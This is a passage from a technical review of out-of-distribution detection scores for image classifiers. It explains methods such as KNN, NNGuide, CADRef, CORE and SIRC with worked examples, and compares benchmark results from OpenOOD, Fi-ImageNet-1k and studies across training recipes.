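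On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 29.15% for KNN, 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38.02% for energy. The Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than KNN on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%), but a much higher one on the other two. A normality test rejected the hypothesis that the features of each class were Gaussian.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, KNN did very well on textures (FPR95 of 10.90%) but poorly on Places scenes (78.15%). Its average AUROC of 84.37% was below energy's 86.17%. With a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, KNN's AUROC rose to 90.91%. KNN therefore needs features that separate ID from OOD inputs.

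Normalisation was essential on the contrastive network, where it lowered FPR95 by 61 points. ID features there were longer than OOD features, so the distances between ID features were also large.

Storing every training feature takes a lot of memory, so users may want to keep only a sample. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% worked as well as the full set on ResNet-50, after they reduced k in proportion. On a ViT-B/16, however, *CORE* reports an AUROC of 77.8% with all the training features, 37.0% with 10% and 44.8% with 1%. *CORE* attributes the drop to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others.

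Sampling may also explain why two papers disagree about KNN on this architecture. Sun and colleagues found KNN far better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an average FPR95 of 38.0% for KNN and 63.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sampled 1% of the features and found the reverse, with 54.45% for KNN and 39.34% for the Mahalanobis distance. They also used an additional OOD set.

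### NNGuide

The same paper proposes NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with energy because the two make opposite errors. If a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, a fox may land in the narrow gap between them. Logit scores tend to be low near the decision boundary in that gap but can be very high far from all the data. A nearest-neighbour score is low far from the data but may be too coarse to detect the gap.

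NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a guidance term G:

NNGuide = LSE(z) · G, where G = (1/k) Σ s_i cos(h_i, h).

Here h_i is a stored training feature and s_i is its energy score. The sum runs over the k stored features with the largest products s_i cos(h_i, h). By default, the detector stores 1% of the training features and uses k = 10.

Suppose an ID image has an energy score of 10 and an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to its neighbours. A distant OOD image has an energy score of 12 but an average similarity of only 0.4 to its neighbours. If all the neighbours have energy scores of 10, NNGuide gives the ID image 90 and the OOD image 48, which reverses their order under energy alone.

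Weighting by s_i favours neighbours with high energy scores. A stored feature with a cosine of 0.9 and an energy score of 5 contributes 4.5, while one with a cosine of 0.8 and an energy score of 10 contributes 8. Unusual training images and those near class boundaries have lower scores, so they count for less.

Park and colleagues removed parts of the detector to see which ones mattered on an ImageNet ResNet-50, averaging over five OOD sets.

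| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.01 | 90.80 |
| KNN | 42.73 | 90.19 |
| Energy × KNN | 33.53 | 92.17 |
| NNGuide without the weights s_i | 36.23 | 91.81 |
| Guidance term G alone | 30.31 | 91.58 |
| NNGuide | 27.81 | 92.89 |

The guidance term alone had a lower FPR95 than the simple product of energy and KNN. Much of the improvement therefore came from weighting the neighbours.

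NNGuide improved on energy by both measures on all four ImageNet networks in the paper. On RegNet, FPR95 fell from 24.73% to 16.53%, but on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 66.27% to 64.56%. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to that network's weak features and weak logits, and they found that NNGuide's performance closely followed that of the logit score it started from. The feature and logit parts of a combined score can also carry much the same information. *CORE* measured a correlation of 0.75 between them on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with house numbers as the OOD images.

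### CADRef

CADRef separates the ways in which a feature can differ from its predicted class's mean. Ling, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *CADRef*, begin with a simpler score, CARef, which is the negative of the relative error

E = ‖h − μ_ŷ‖₁ / ‖h‖₁.

They average training features by predicted class, so the method needs no labels.

Dividing by the feature's length makes the error larger for short features than for long ones. If h points along the class mean but is c times as long, the error E is |c − 1|/c. A feature half as long as the mean has an error of 1, while one twice as long has an error of 0.5. This suits networks whose OOD features are short. On ResNet-50, dividing by length raised the AUROC of the L1 distance from 74.26% to 89.94%. On ViT-B/16, where OOD features were usually longer than ID features, it still gave a small gain, from 85.16% to 86.84%.

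CADRef then splits the error E by its effect on the predicted class's logit. E_p is the error from entries of h − μ_ŷ that have the same sign as the corresponding weight and so raise the logit. E_n is the error from entries with the opposite sign, which lower it, so E_p + E_n = E.

For example, let the predicted class have weights (1.5, 0.8, −0.7, −1.2) and mean (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5), and let h = (4, 1, 1, 0).

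| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the mean | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Effect on the logit | 1.5 | −0.8 | −0.35 | 0.6 |
| Part of the error | E_p | E_n | E_n | E_p |

The L1 length of h is 6, and each part has a total difference of 1.5, so E_p and E_n are both 0.25.

Ling and colleagues found that E_p was a poor score by itself. Among inputs with high energy scores, ID and OOD images had similar values of E_p. They therefore divide it by the input's own logit score S, usually the energy score, and divide E_n by the average S̄ over the training images:

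CADRef = −(E_p / S + E_n / S̄).

If S̄ is 10, the example scores −0.05 when S is also 10, and −0.075 when S is 5. The same deviation from the class mean therefore lowers the score more when the logits are low.

They tested the detector on seven ImageNet networks, four of them convolutional (ResNet-50, RegNetX-8GF, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B) and three with transformer components (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T). The table gives averages over these networks and six OOD sets.

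| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 71.80 | 69.95 |
| ViM | 84.80 | 59.97 |
| CARef | 87.74 | 52.59 |
| E_p alone | 82.52 | 65.67 |
| E_n alone | 87.70 | 51.82 |
| E_p / S | 87.58 | 52.43 |
| CADRef | 88.19 | 50.30 |

Most of CADRef's advantage over ViM came from the relative error, which CARef already uses. Splitting and scaling this error raised AUROC by only 0.45 points and lowered FPR95 by 2.3 points. The AUROC gain was larger on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, from 88.34% to 90.55%, though ViM did slightly better at 91.49%.

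The choice of logit score also matters. Scaling by the maximum logit gave nearly the same ImageNet average as scaling by energy, but scaling by MSP lowered AUROC to 85.97%, below CARef. Ling and colleagues do not explain the drop. It probably occurs because an ambiguous ID photograph can have an MSP of 0.3, and dividing E_p by 0.3 more than triples it.

On the hardest OOD sets, using the logits could lower AUROC. On ImageNet-O, energy's AUROC was only 50.25%, and adding it lowered AUROC from 78.03% for CARef to 75.29% for CADRef. On NINCO, where energy reached 72.41%, adding it raised AUROC from 83.65% to 85.36%.

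*GAFD-CC* (2025) criticises CADRef for basing the split on the predicted class's weight vector alone. As a result, an OOD input with one very large logit can be mistaken for in-distribution even if its other logits are nearly uniform. However, a large logit score reduces only the E_p term, so CADRef can still reject such an input if its E_n is large.

### CORE

CORE also uses the predicted class's weight vector, but it splits the feature by direction. The part parallel to the weight vector is

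h∥ = (w_ŷ·h / ‖w_ŷ‖²) w_ŷ,

and the orthogonal part is h⊥ = h − h∥. Apart from the bias, h∥ alone determines the predicted class's logit.

The detector averages h⊥ over the training images of each class to get a typical direction, m_k. For a new input, it computes cos(h⊥, m_ŷ), which is high if the orthogonal part points in the usual direction for the predicted class. It standardises this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on ID training data, and adds them:

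CORE = standardised LSE(z) + standardised cos(h⊥, m_ŷ).

ViM measures the length of the leftover part of the feature, using the same subspace for every class. CORE measures whether its own leftover part points in the right direction for a particular class, so it can reject an input whose cat logit is typical of cats but whose other features are not.

For the two images with identical logits, the cat weight vector is now (2, 1, 1, 0), so the first image has h∥ = (1.67, 0.83, 0.83, 0) and h⊥ = (0.33, 0.17, −0.83, 0.8). If the average cat feature is (2, 1, 0, 0), the typical direction is along (0.33, 0.17, −0.83, 0). The cosine between h⊥ and this direction is 0.75 for the first image and 0.29 for the second.

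h⊥ doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it can affect the others, so *CORE* is only partly right to describe it as information that the classifier discards. In the example, h∥ alone would give dog a logit of 2.5, and h⊥ lowers it to 2. Energy uses all the logits, so it partly depends on h⊥, and the two scores aren't fully separate. Their correlation was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another, well below NNGuide's 0.75.

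The table gives the AUROC of each part and of the sum, averaged over eight OOD sets for each network.

| Network and training set | Energy | Cosine of h⊥ | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1K | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
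| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 |

The sum beat both parts on all five networks. The cosine was better than energy on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that the shorter feature vectors on CIFAR-100 make the typical directions noisier.

According to the paper, adding the scores rejects an input if either one is unusually low. A sum doesn't guarantee this, because an energy score two standard deviations above average cancels a cosine score two below. A soft minimum of the two scores follows the rule more closely, but its average AUROC was lower than the sum's, at 83.8%. Letting a high score offset a low one therefore seems to help.

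CORE needs little data or computation. On ImageNet, using about 13 training images per class instead of the full training set lowered AUROC by at most 0.8 points. For a ResNet-50, the stored directions take up about 8 megabytes.

Near-OOD inputs can have an orthogonal part similar to that of an ID class. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, CORE's AUROC was 77.4%, below the energy score's 79.2%.

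### SIRC and the classifier's own errors

All the tests above treat a misclassified ID image as one the detector should accept. But a user who wants correct answers would rather reject it. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) studies detectors that must accept correctly classified ID images and reject both misclassified ones and OOD inputs.

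This goal can favour MSP, because cross-entropy training fits the softmax to the probability that each label is correct. The dog photograph with two tied breeds had an MSP of 0.50, which was misleading for OOD detection. But the classifier has only about an even chance of naming the right breed, so a user who wants correct answers may prefer to reject the photograph.

Xia and Bouganis found that energy's advantage in one OOD test came from this difference. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and iNaturalist as the OOD data, energy gave misclassified ID images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones than MSP did. Energy didn't separate OOD images from correctly classified ID images any better than MSP.

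Their method, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), adds a feature score to the softmax confidence while mostly preserving MSP's ability to detect errors. With MSP as the confidence score, it is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

S₂ is a feature score, such as the L1 length or the negative of ViM's residual length, that should be lower for OOD inputs. The constant a is three standard deviations below the ID average of S₂, and b is one divided by the standard deviation.

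For a typical ID value of S₂, the exponential is 0.05, so SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as MSP does. An image with an MSP of 0.9 then scores −0.105. If its S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the exponential is 7.39 and the score drops to −0.839, which is lower than the −0.525 of an image with an MSP of 0.5 and a typical S₂.

The next table uses a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. The first two columns of figures show results for the ResNet-50, with the OOD figures averaged over nine test sets. The last two show how many errors and OOD images the detector would accept out of 10,000 inputs, calculated from those rates and the network's 19.01% error rate.

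| Score | Errors accepted | OOD images accepted | Total accepted if 1% are OOD | Total accepted if 50% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 1,024 | 2,658 |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 1,349 | 2,429 |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 1,509 | 2,650 |
| SIRC with residual | 52.1% | 35.0% | 1,015 | 2,244 |

When OOD inputs are rare, most of the harmful inputs are in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and MSP is clearly better than energy or ViM. Energy does better than MSP when half the inputs are OOD. The choice also depends on whether accepting an OOD input does more harm than accepting a misclassified one.

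A misleading feature score also harms SIRC less than ViM. On colonoscopy images, the residual's AUROC was only 38.09%. ViM accepted 44.55% of these images, compared with 14.19% for energy alone. SIRC with the residual accepted 27.31%, close to MSP's 26.52%. On OOD images from ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, SIRC did not improve on MSP, with AUROCs of 85.52% and 85.59% respectively.

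The formula limits how much the feature score S₂ can correct the MSP. If MSP is exactly 1, SIRC is 0, its highest possible value, regardless of S₂. An OOD input can therefore still be accepted as in-distribution if the model gives one class nearly all the probability, even if the input's features lie far from the training data.

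## How the scores compare on shared benchmarks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, even for MSP, the simplest score. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, its average FPR95 was 49.06% in tests by Liang and colleagues but 72.0% in tests by Müller and Hein. MSP has no settings to tune, so the difference must come from the test images or the networks' training.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets. Some popular datasets also favour or penalise particular detectors. The resized LSUN images in early CIFAR tests contain obvious artifacts that make them easy to detect. ImageNet-O consists of images that fooled a ResNet, which puts MSP at a disadvantage. Some researchers also tuned their detectors on the same OOD data they used for testing, as Lee and colleagues did in their main Mahalanobis experiments.

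### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) to hold these choices fixed. It covers about 40 detection methods, including some that retrain the network. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 three times with ordinary cross-entropy and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a publicly available ResNet-50.

Each detector's settings were tuned on separate OOD images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. For CIFAR, these validation images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, they come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets.

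Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID images, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by using differences in image style. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

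The table gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC. These are historical results from 2023, before Mahalanobis++ and several other detectors existed.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / – | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
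| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | – / 82.40 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 72.08 / 92.68 |

Several rankings reverse between columns. KNN is the best of these scores on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it is almost five points below MSP. ViM leads on far-OOD images for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, but MSP beats it on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The relative Mahalanobis distance has the highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, but on far-OOD images it beats only MSP and the plain Mahalanobis distance.

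The AUROCs of the maximum logit and energy scores stay within 0.6 points of each other. On ImageNet-1K, both beat MSP by about four points on far-OOD images but by almost nothing on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, MSP leads the maximum logit by half a point on near-OOD images, but the maximum logit's AUROC varied by about that much between training runs.

Other detectors had even larger reversals. GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC was 57.55% on CIFAR-10 and 90.25% on ImageNet-1K. ASH had the highest AUROC of any post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K, at 78.17% for near-OOD and 95.74% for far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-10 it was more than 12 points below MSP for both. ASH also did much worse on transformers than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better.

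A second test added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the ID images. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most detectors, and to 60.79% for MSP. The ResNet-50 classified only 54.35% of this enlarged ID set correctly, so MSP probably gave low scores to many ID images that the network misclassified.

### ID images in the OOD test sets

A shared test set can still contain mislabeled images. A street photograph may be labeled OOD because it comes from a dataset of scenes. If it shows a traffic light, which is an ImageNet class, a detector is right to accept it as in-distribution.

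ID images in an OOD dataset distort the results of good detectors more than those of weak ones. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD dataset show ID objects. If a detector accepts 95% of those images and 10% of the genuine OOD images, its measured FPR95 is 27% instead of 10%. If a weaker detector also accepts 95% of the ID images but 50% of the genuine OOD images, its measured FPR95 is 59% instead of 50%.

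*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for eleven older OOD datasets. It used cleaned samples from the NINCO paper, which drew 400 images from each dataset and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. The table gives FPR95 for EVA02-L, a large transformer, with the best of 21 detectors for each version of each dataset.

| OOD dataset | Images left out of 400 | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
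|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 383 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| Places | 153 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

FPR95 fell on all eleven datasets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. Many earlier papers tested on Textures and Places, and SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K. Published error rates on these datasets are therefore probably too high, especially for the strongest combinations of network and detector.

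Some earlier rankings may also be wrong. NNGuide had the lowest FPR95 on the full Places dataset, but Mahalanobis++ had the lowest on the cleaned sample. On SSB-hard, the best detector changed from ViM to energy. The cleaned samples are too small to establish which detector is better when scores are this close, since the standard error for SSB-hard is about three points. But they show that a difference of a few points on a contaminated dataset is weak evidence that one detector is better.

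### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The ImageNet validation set has the opposite error, because some of its images belong to none of the thousand classes. ReImageNet, a 2026 project that relabelled all 50,000 images, left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched these for genuine OOD images.

Two annotators examined each image independently. They had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that might be confused with the object. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three had to agree. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name the object and saw nothing in the picture that belonged to an ImageNet class.

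The resulting dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images of 522 concepts. The images include a tayra labelled "weasel", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a cloudy sky labelled "wool". Of the other images, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators excluded 980 as ambiguous.

These images are harder than a typical sample of unknown objects, because people had already mistaken them for members of an ImageNet class. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, which would train a network to confidently label some cloudy skies "wool". The ID and OOD images also come from the same source, so detectors have few differences in style or resolution to exploit.

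Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. Five detectors use only the logits, four change the activations or weights, ten use features, and two combine features with logits. The table gives FPR95 for some of the detectors on four of the networks. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while ViT-B and EVA02-L were also trained on ImageNet-21K. DINOv3-7B learned its features without labels, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K.

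| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.0 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| KNN | 91.5 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
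| fDBD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 82.1 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 73.9 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
| NNGuide | 88.9 | 79.4 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

One of the four Mahalanobis scores had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks and came within 2.3 points of the lowest on the other two. The lowest FPR95 overall was 64.4%, for relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, which means this combination still accepted almost two-thirds of the OOD images. None of another 22 networks had a lower FPR95. For comparison, the lowest FPR95 for EVA02-L was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

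The Mahalanobis family did well, but any one version may not be safe to use everywhere. On DINOv3-7B, the plain distance accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, more than MSP did. The best detector also never led the runner-up by more than 2.8 points, which is a small lead because the standard error with 655 images can be almost two points.

AUROC sometimes shows a larger difference between scores than FPR95 does. On EVA02-L, energy and Mahalanobis++ had similar FPR95s of 67.2% and 65.0%, but their AUROCs were 68.9% and 83.8%. Mahalanobis++ is therefore a much better choice for a user who is willing to reject more than 5% of ID images.

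### One architecture, 56 training recipes

The best detector can change even when the architecture and the ID classes stay the same. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reported that GradNorm beat ViM on a network trained with added noise but lost to it on one trained with automatically chosen image alterations.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied this on a larger scale by running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. Some recipes altered the training images, some used adversarial examples or contrastive losses, and others combined newer techniques for raising accuracy. The OOD images came from the five datasets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K, two datasets of digits and clothing, and a set of synthetic images.

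No detector was best for every recipe. Scale had the best average rank, at 5.15, so about four other detectors beat it on a typical network. Scale, ASH and ReAct, which caps unusually large feature entries, did their best or nearly their best on the network with the original training recipe. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on such networks, so published results may overstate how well these methods work elsewhere. fDBD was more consistent. Its average AUROC was only 2.17 points lower than its AUROC on the original network.

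Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The type of OOD image accounted for 34%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. This share measures how much a detector's advantage changes from one network to another. It rose to 33.4% when they left out the near-OOD images, which were hard for every detector.

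Average AUROC rose with network accuracy up to the original network's accuracy of 76.19%, then declined slightly. Some training recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of maximum logits and make ID and OOD inputs overlap more. For networks trained this way, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, which measures correlations between features at several layers.

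GRAM's results also show that detectors with the same name may not be equivalent. In OpenOOD v1.5, GRAM had a near-OOD AUROC of only 61.70% on ImageNet-1K, well below MSP. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation that follows the original method more closely, and GRAM was among their best detectors, with an average rank of 6.54. Their additional OOD datasets may also have improved its rank.

### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

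Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that changing the score can't fix the underlying problem, which is that neither feature scores nor logit scores measure whether an input belongs to an unknown class. Feature scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which class to choose.

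A ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) shows how features can fail. It classified 95% of ID test images correctly, but when dogs were the OOD images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely.

Even when the features contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, a detector may not use the feature directions that show it. Li and colleagues used real OOD images to choose the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't choose directions this way.

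Logit scores have a different weakness, which is that they can wrongly flag ID images as OOD when the labels are ambiguous. When the ID images were ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes, the scores' AUROC was only about 60% against ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked dataset of images from other ImageNet-21K classes. Logit scores can also miss OOD images. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ID images, and the scores separated the two no better than chance.

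Combining the two kinds of score doesn't remove these errors when both fail on the same images. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, which improved detection for some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Training the network with an extra class for "anything else" helped only when the later OOD images resembled the examples in that class.

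The objection also applies to density estimates. Suppose ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect estimate of ID density assigns the same density to inputs at −2 and 2, although an input at 2 is much more likely to be OOD. Scoring by ID density gives an AUROC of about 86%, while scoring by the ratio of the two densities, which the relative Mahalanobis distance can only approximate, gives 92%.

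These scores offer no guarantee, but the best reply is that a detector doesn't have to measure class membership directly. It is useful if its score usually differs between ID and OOD inputs. How often it does depends on the network and the inputs, and the three-class example is close to the worst case. A network that must distinguish a thousand classes, including many dog breeds, has to learn far more varied features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection.

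Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues support this reply. On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector had an FPR95 of 64.1% on a ResNet-50 and 18.8% on EVA02-L. Part of this improvement may come from EVA02-L's earlier training on ImageNet-21K, the source of the OOD images, because unknown classes may be easier to detect if the network saw them in earlier training. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowered the best FPR95 in all seven matched pairs of networks, by 4.7 points on average.

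Li and colleagues also call part of the remaining error irreducible, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They estimate this error by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features. If OOD features lie in the middle of a ring of ID clusters, distance to the nearest cluster can separate the two groups well even though a linear boundary can't.

The criticism that detectors only measure uncertainty about the label applies more to MSP than to feature scores. Krumpl and colleagues tested how well each score separated OOD images from ID images that the network classified correctly, and then from ID images it misclassified. MSP's AUROC fell from 90.72% to 67.70%, while KNN's fell only from 89.13% to 83.96%. GRAM's stayed at about 89.7%. GRAM was also no better than chance at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, so its OOD detection can't come from detecting classification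 errors.

The missing information about unknown classes can still be the main obstacle. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that, like CLIP, match images to text, and added the names of possible OOD classes to the softmax denominator. With names that GPT-5.4 suggested for each ImageNet class, average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 58.6%. With the correct names of the OOD objects, which a real user wouldn't have, it fell to 13.8%. The models' features could therefore distinguish most of the unknown objects from the ImageNet classes, but the detector needed the correct names to compare them with.

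## Whether feature clustering predicts which score works

The best score varies from network to network, and users with a new classifier usually have no OOD images on which to compare scores. They can measure how tightly the training features cluster by class, which would help them choose a score if clustering predicted which scores work well on that network.

### Matching scores to networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this idea with 22 scores, half computed from the network's outputs and half from its features. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT. Each training run used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or SuperCIFAR-100, which merges the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broad ones. They trained VGG-13 with three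 different losses and used five random seeds for each combination.

The OOD images came from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers. For each training set, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted these collections into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space. These labels are relative. OpenOOD treats scenes, textures and house numbers as far-OOD for CIFAR classifiers, so even the "near" group contains no closely related objects.

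They then ranked the scores by how well they separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images. For each setting, they used statistical tests to form a top group of the best-ranked score and any others not significantly different from it. The table shows the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

| OOD group | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader |
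| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual length, ViM |

Reconstruction error is very similar to ViM's residual length, and its kernel version also allows for curved patterns in the features. pNML measures how easily the last layer could fit any label to the input if it were retrained with that input included.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described clustering with eight measures of neural collapse. Three describe how evenly the class means are arranged, and three do the same for the weight vectors. The seventh is the ratio of within-class to between-class spread, or spread ratio, which Zhang and Xiang call WFC. The eighth is the mismatch between the class means and the weight vectors. Its average for each training set ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 on VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViTs.

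The results in the table are consistent with the idea that feature clustering predicts which score works. CTM and fDBD, which measure how clearly a feature belongs to one class, did best on the network with tight, well-aligned clusters. Scores that measure unusual feature content outside the main directions did best on the ViTs. But the ViTs also differed in architecture and pre-training, so this comparison alone can't show that clustering was responsible.

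Comparing similar networks gives better evidence. For every pair of networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculated how much their collapse measures differed and how much their detector rankings differed. The correlation between the two differences was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 in the three groups of VGG-13 networks, one for each loss, and 0.70 in the ViT group. Networks with similar clustering tended to have similar detector rankings. The correlation remained significant in all four groups after they controlled for classification performance, and in three after they also controlled for the training set.

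### Choosing a detector from collapse measures alone

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier next tried to choose detectors for an architecture they had not used to fit their method. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression on the VGG-13 networks to predict from the eight measures whether that score would be in the top group. They then used the same regressions, without refitting, to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18 network.

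The shortlists were evaluated by regret, the difference in error between the best detector on the list and the best detector overall. Suppose detectors A, B and C have errors of 20, 21 and 26. A shortlist of B and C has a regret of 1, while always using C has a regret of 6.

The error measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. As the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest, the detector accepts more inputs. AUGRC averages, over all these thresholds, the share of all inputs that are both harmful and accepted. If a share π of the inputs is OOD and the rest are correctly classified ID inputs, it equals

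AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2.

Within one test it therefore ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does. The table gives the average regret.

| Choice of detector | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fixed score (CTM) | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist from collapse measures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Shortlists chosen with the collapse measures reduced regret by 55%, 75% and 80% compared with always using CTM. Much of that reduction comes from having eight detectors to choose from instead of one, since even a random shortlist beat CTM. Compared with random shortlists, the reductions were 36%, 36% and 65%. Regret is also calculated as if the user can pick the best detector on the shortlist, which normally requires OOD examples.

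The differences are small in absolute terms. The AUGRC figures appear to be in thousandths, because the paper reports one improvement of 38.6, which would be impossible in percentages. On that scale, if half the inputs are OOD, CTM's regret corresponds to an AUROC 0.8 to 1.4 points below the best available, and the predicted shortlists' regret corresponds to a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

The fitted models associated CTM with tight clusters whose means align with the weight vectors, and fDBD and NCI with networks where means and weights differ. The result for NCI is surprising because its derivation assumes that means and weights align. One possible reason is that when they align, the weight vectors add little to the class means, so CTM can do just as well.

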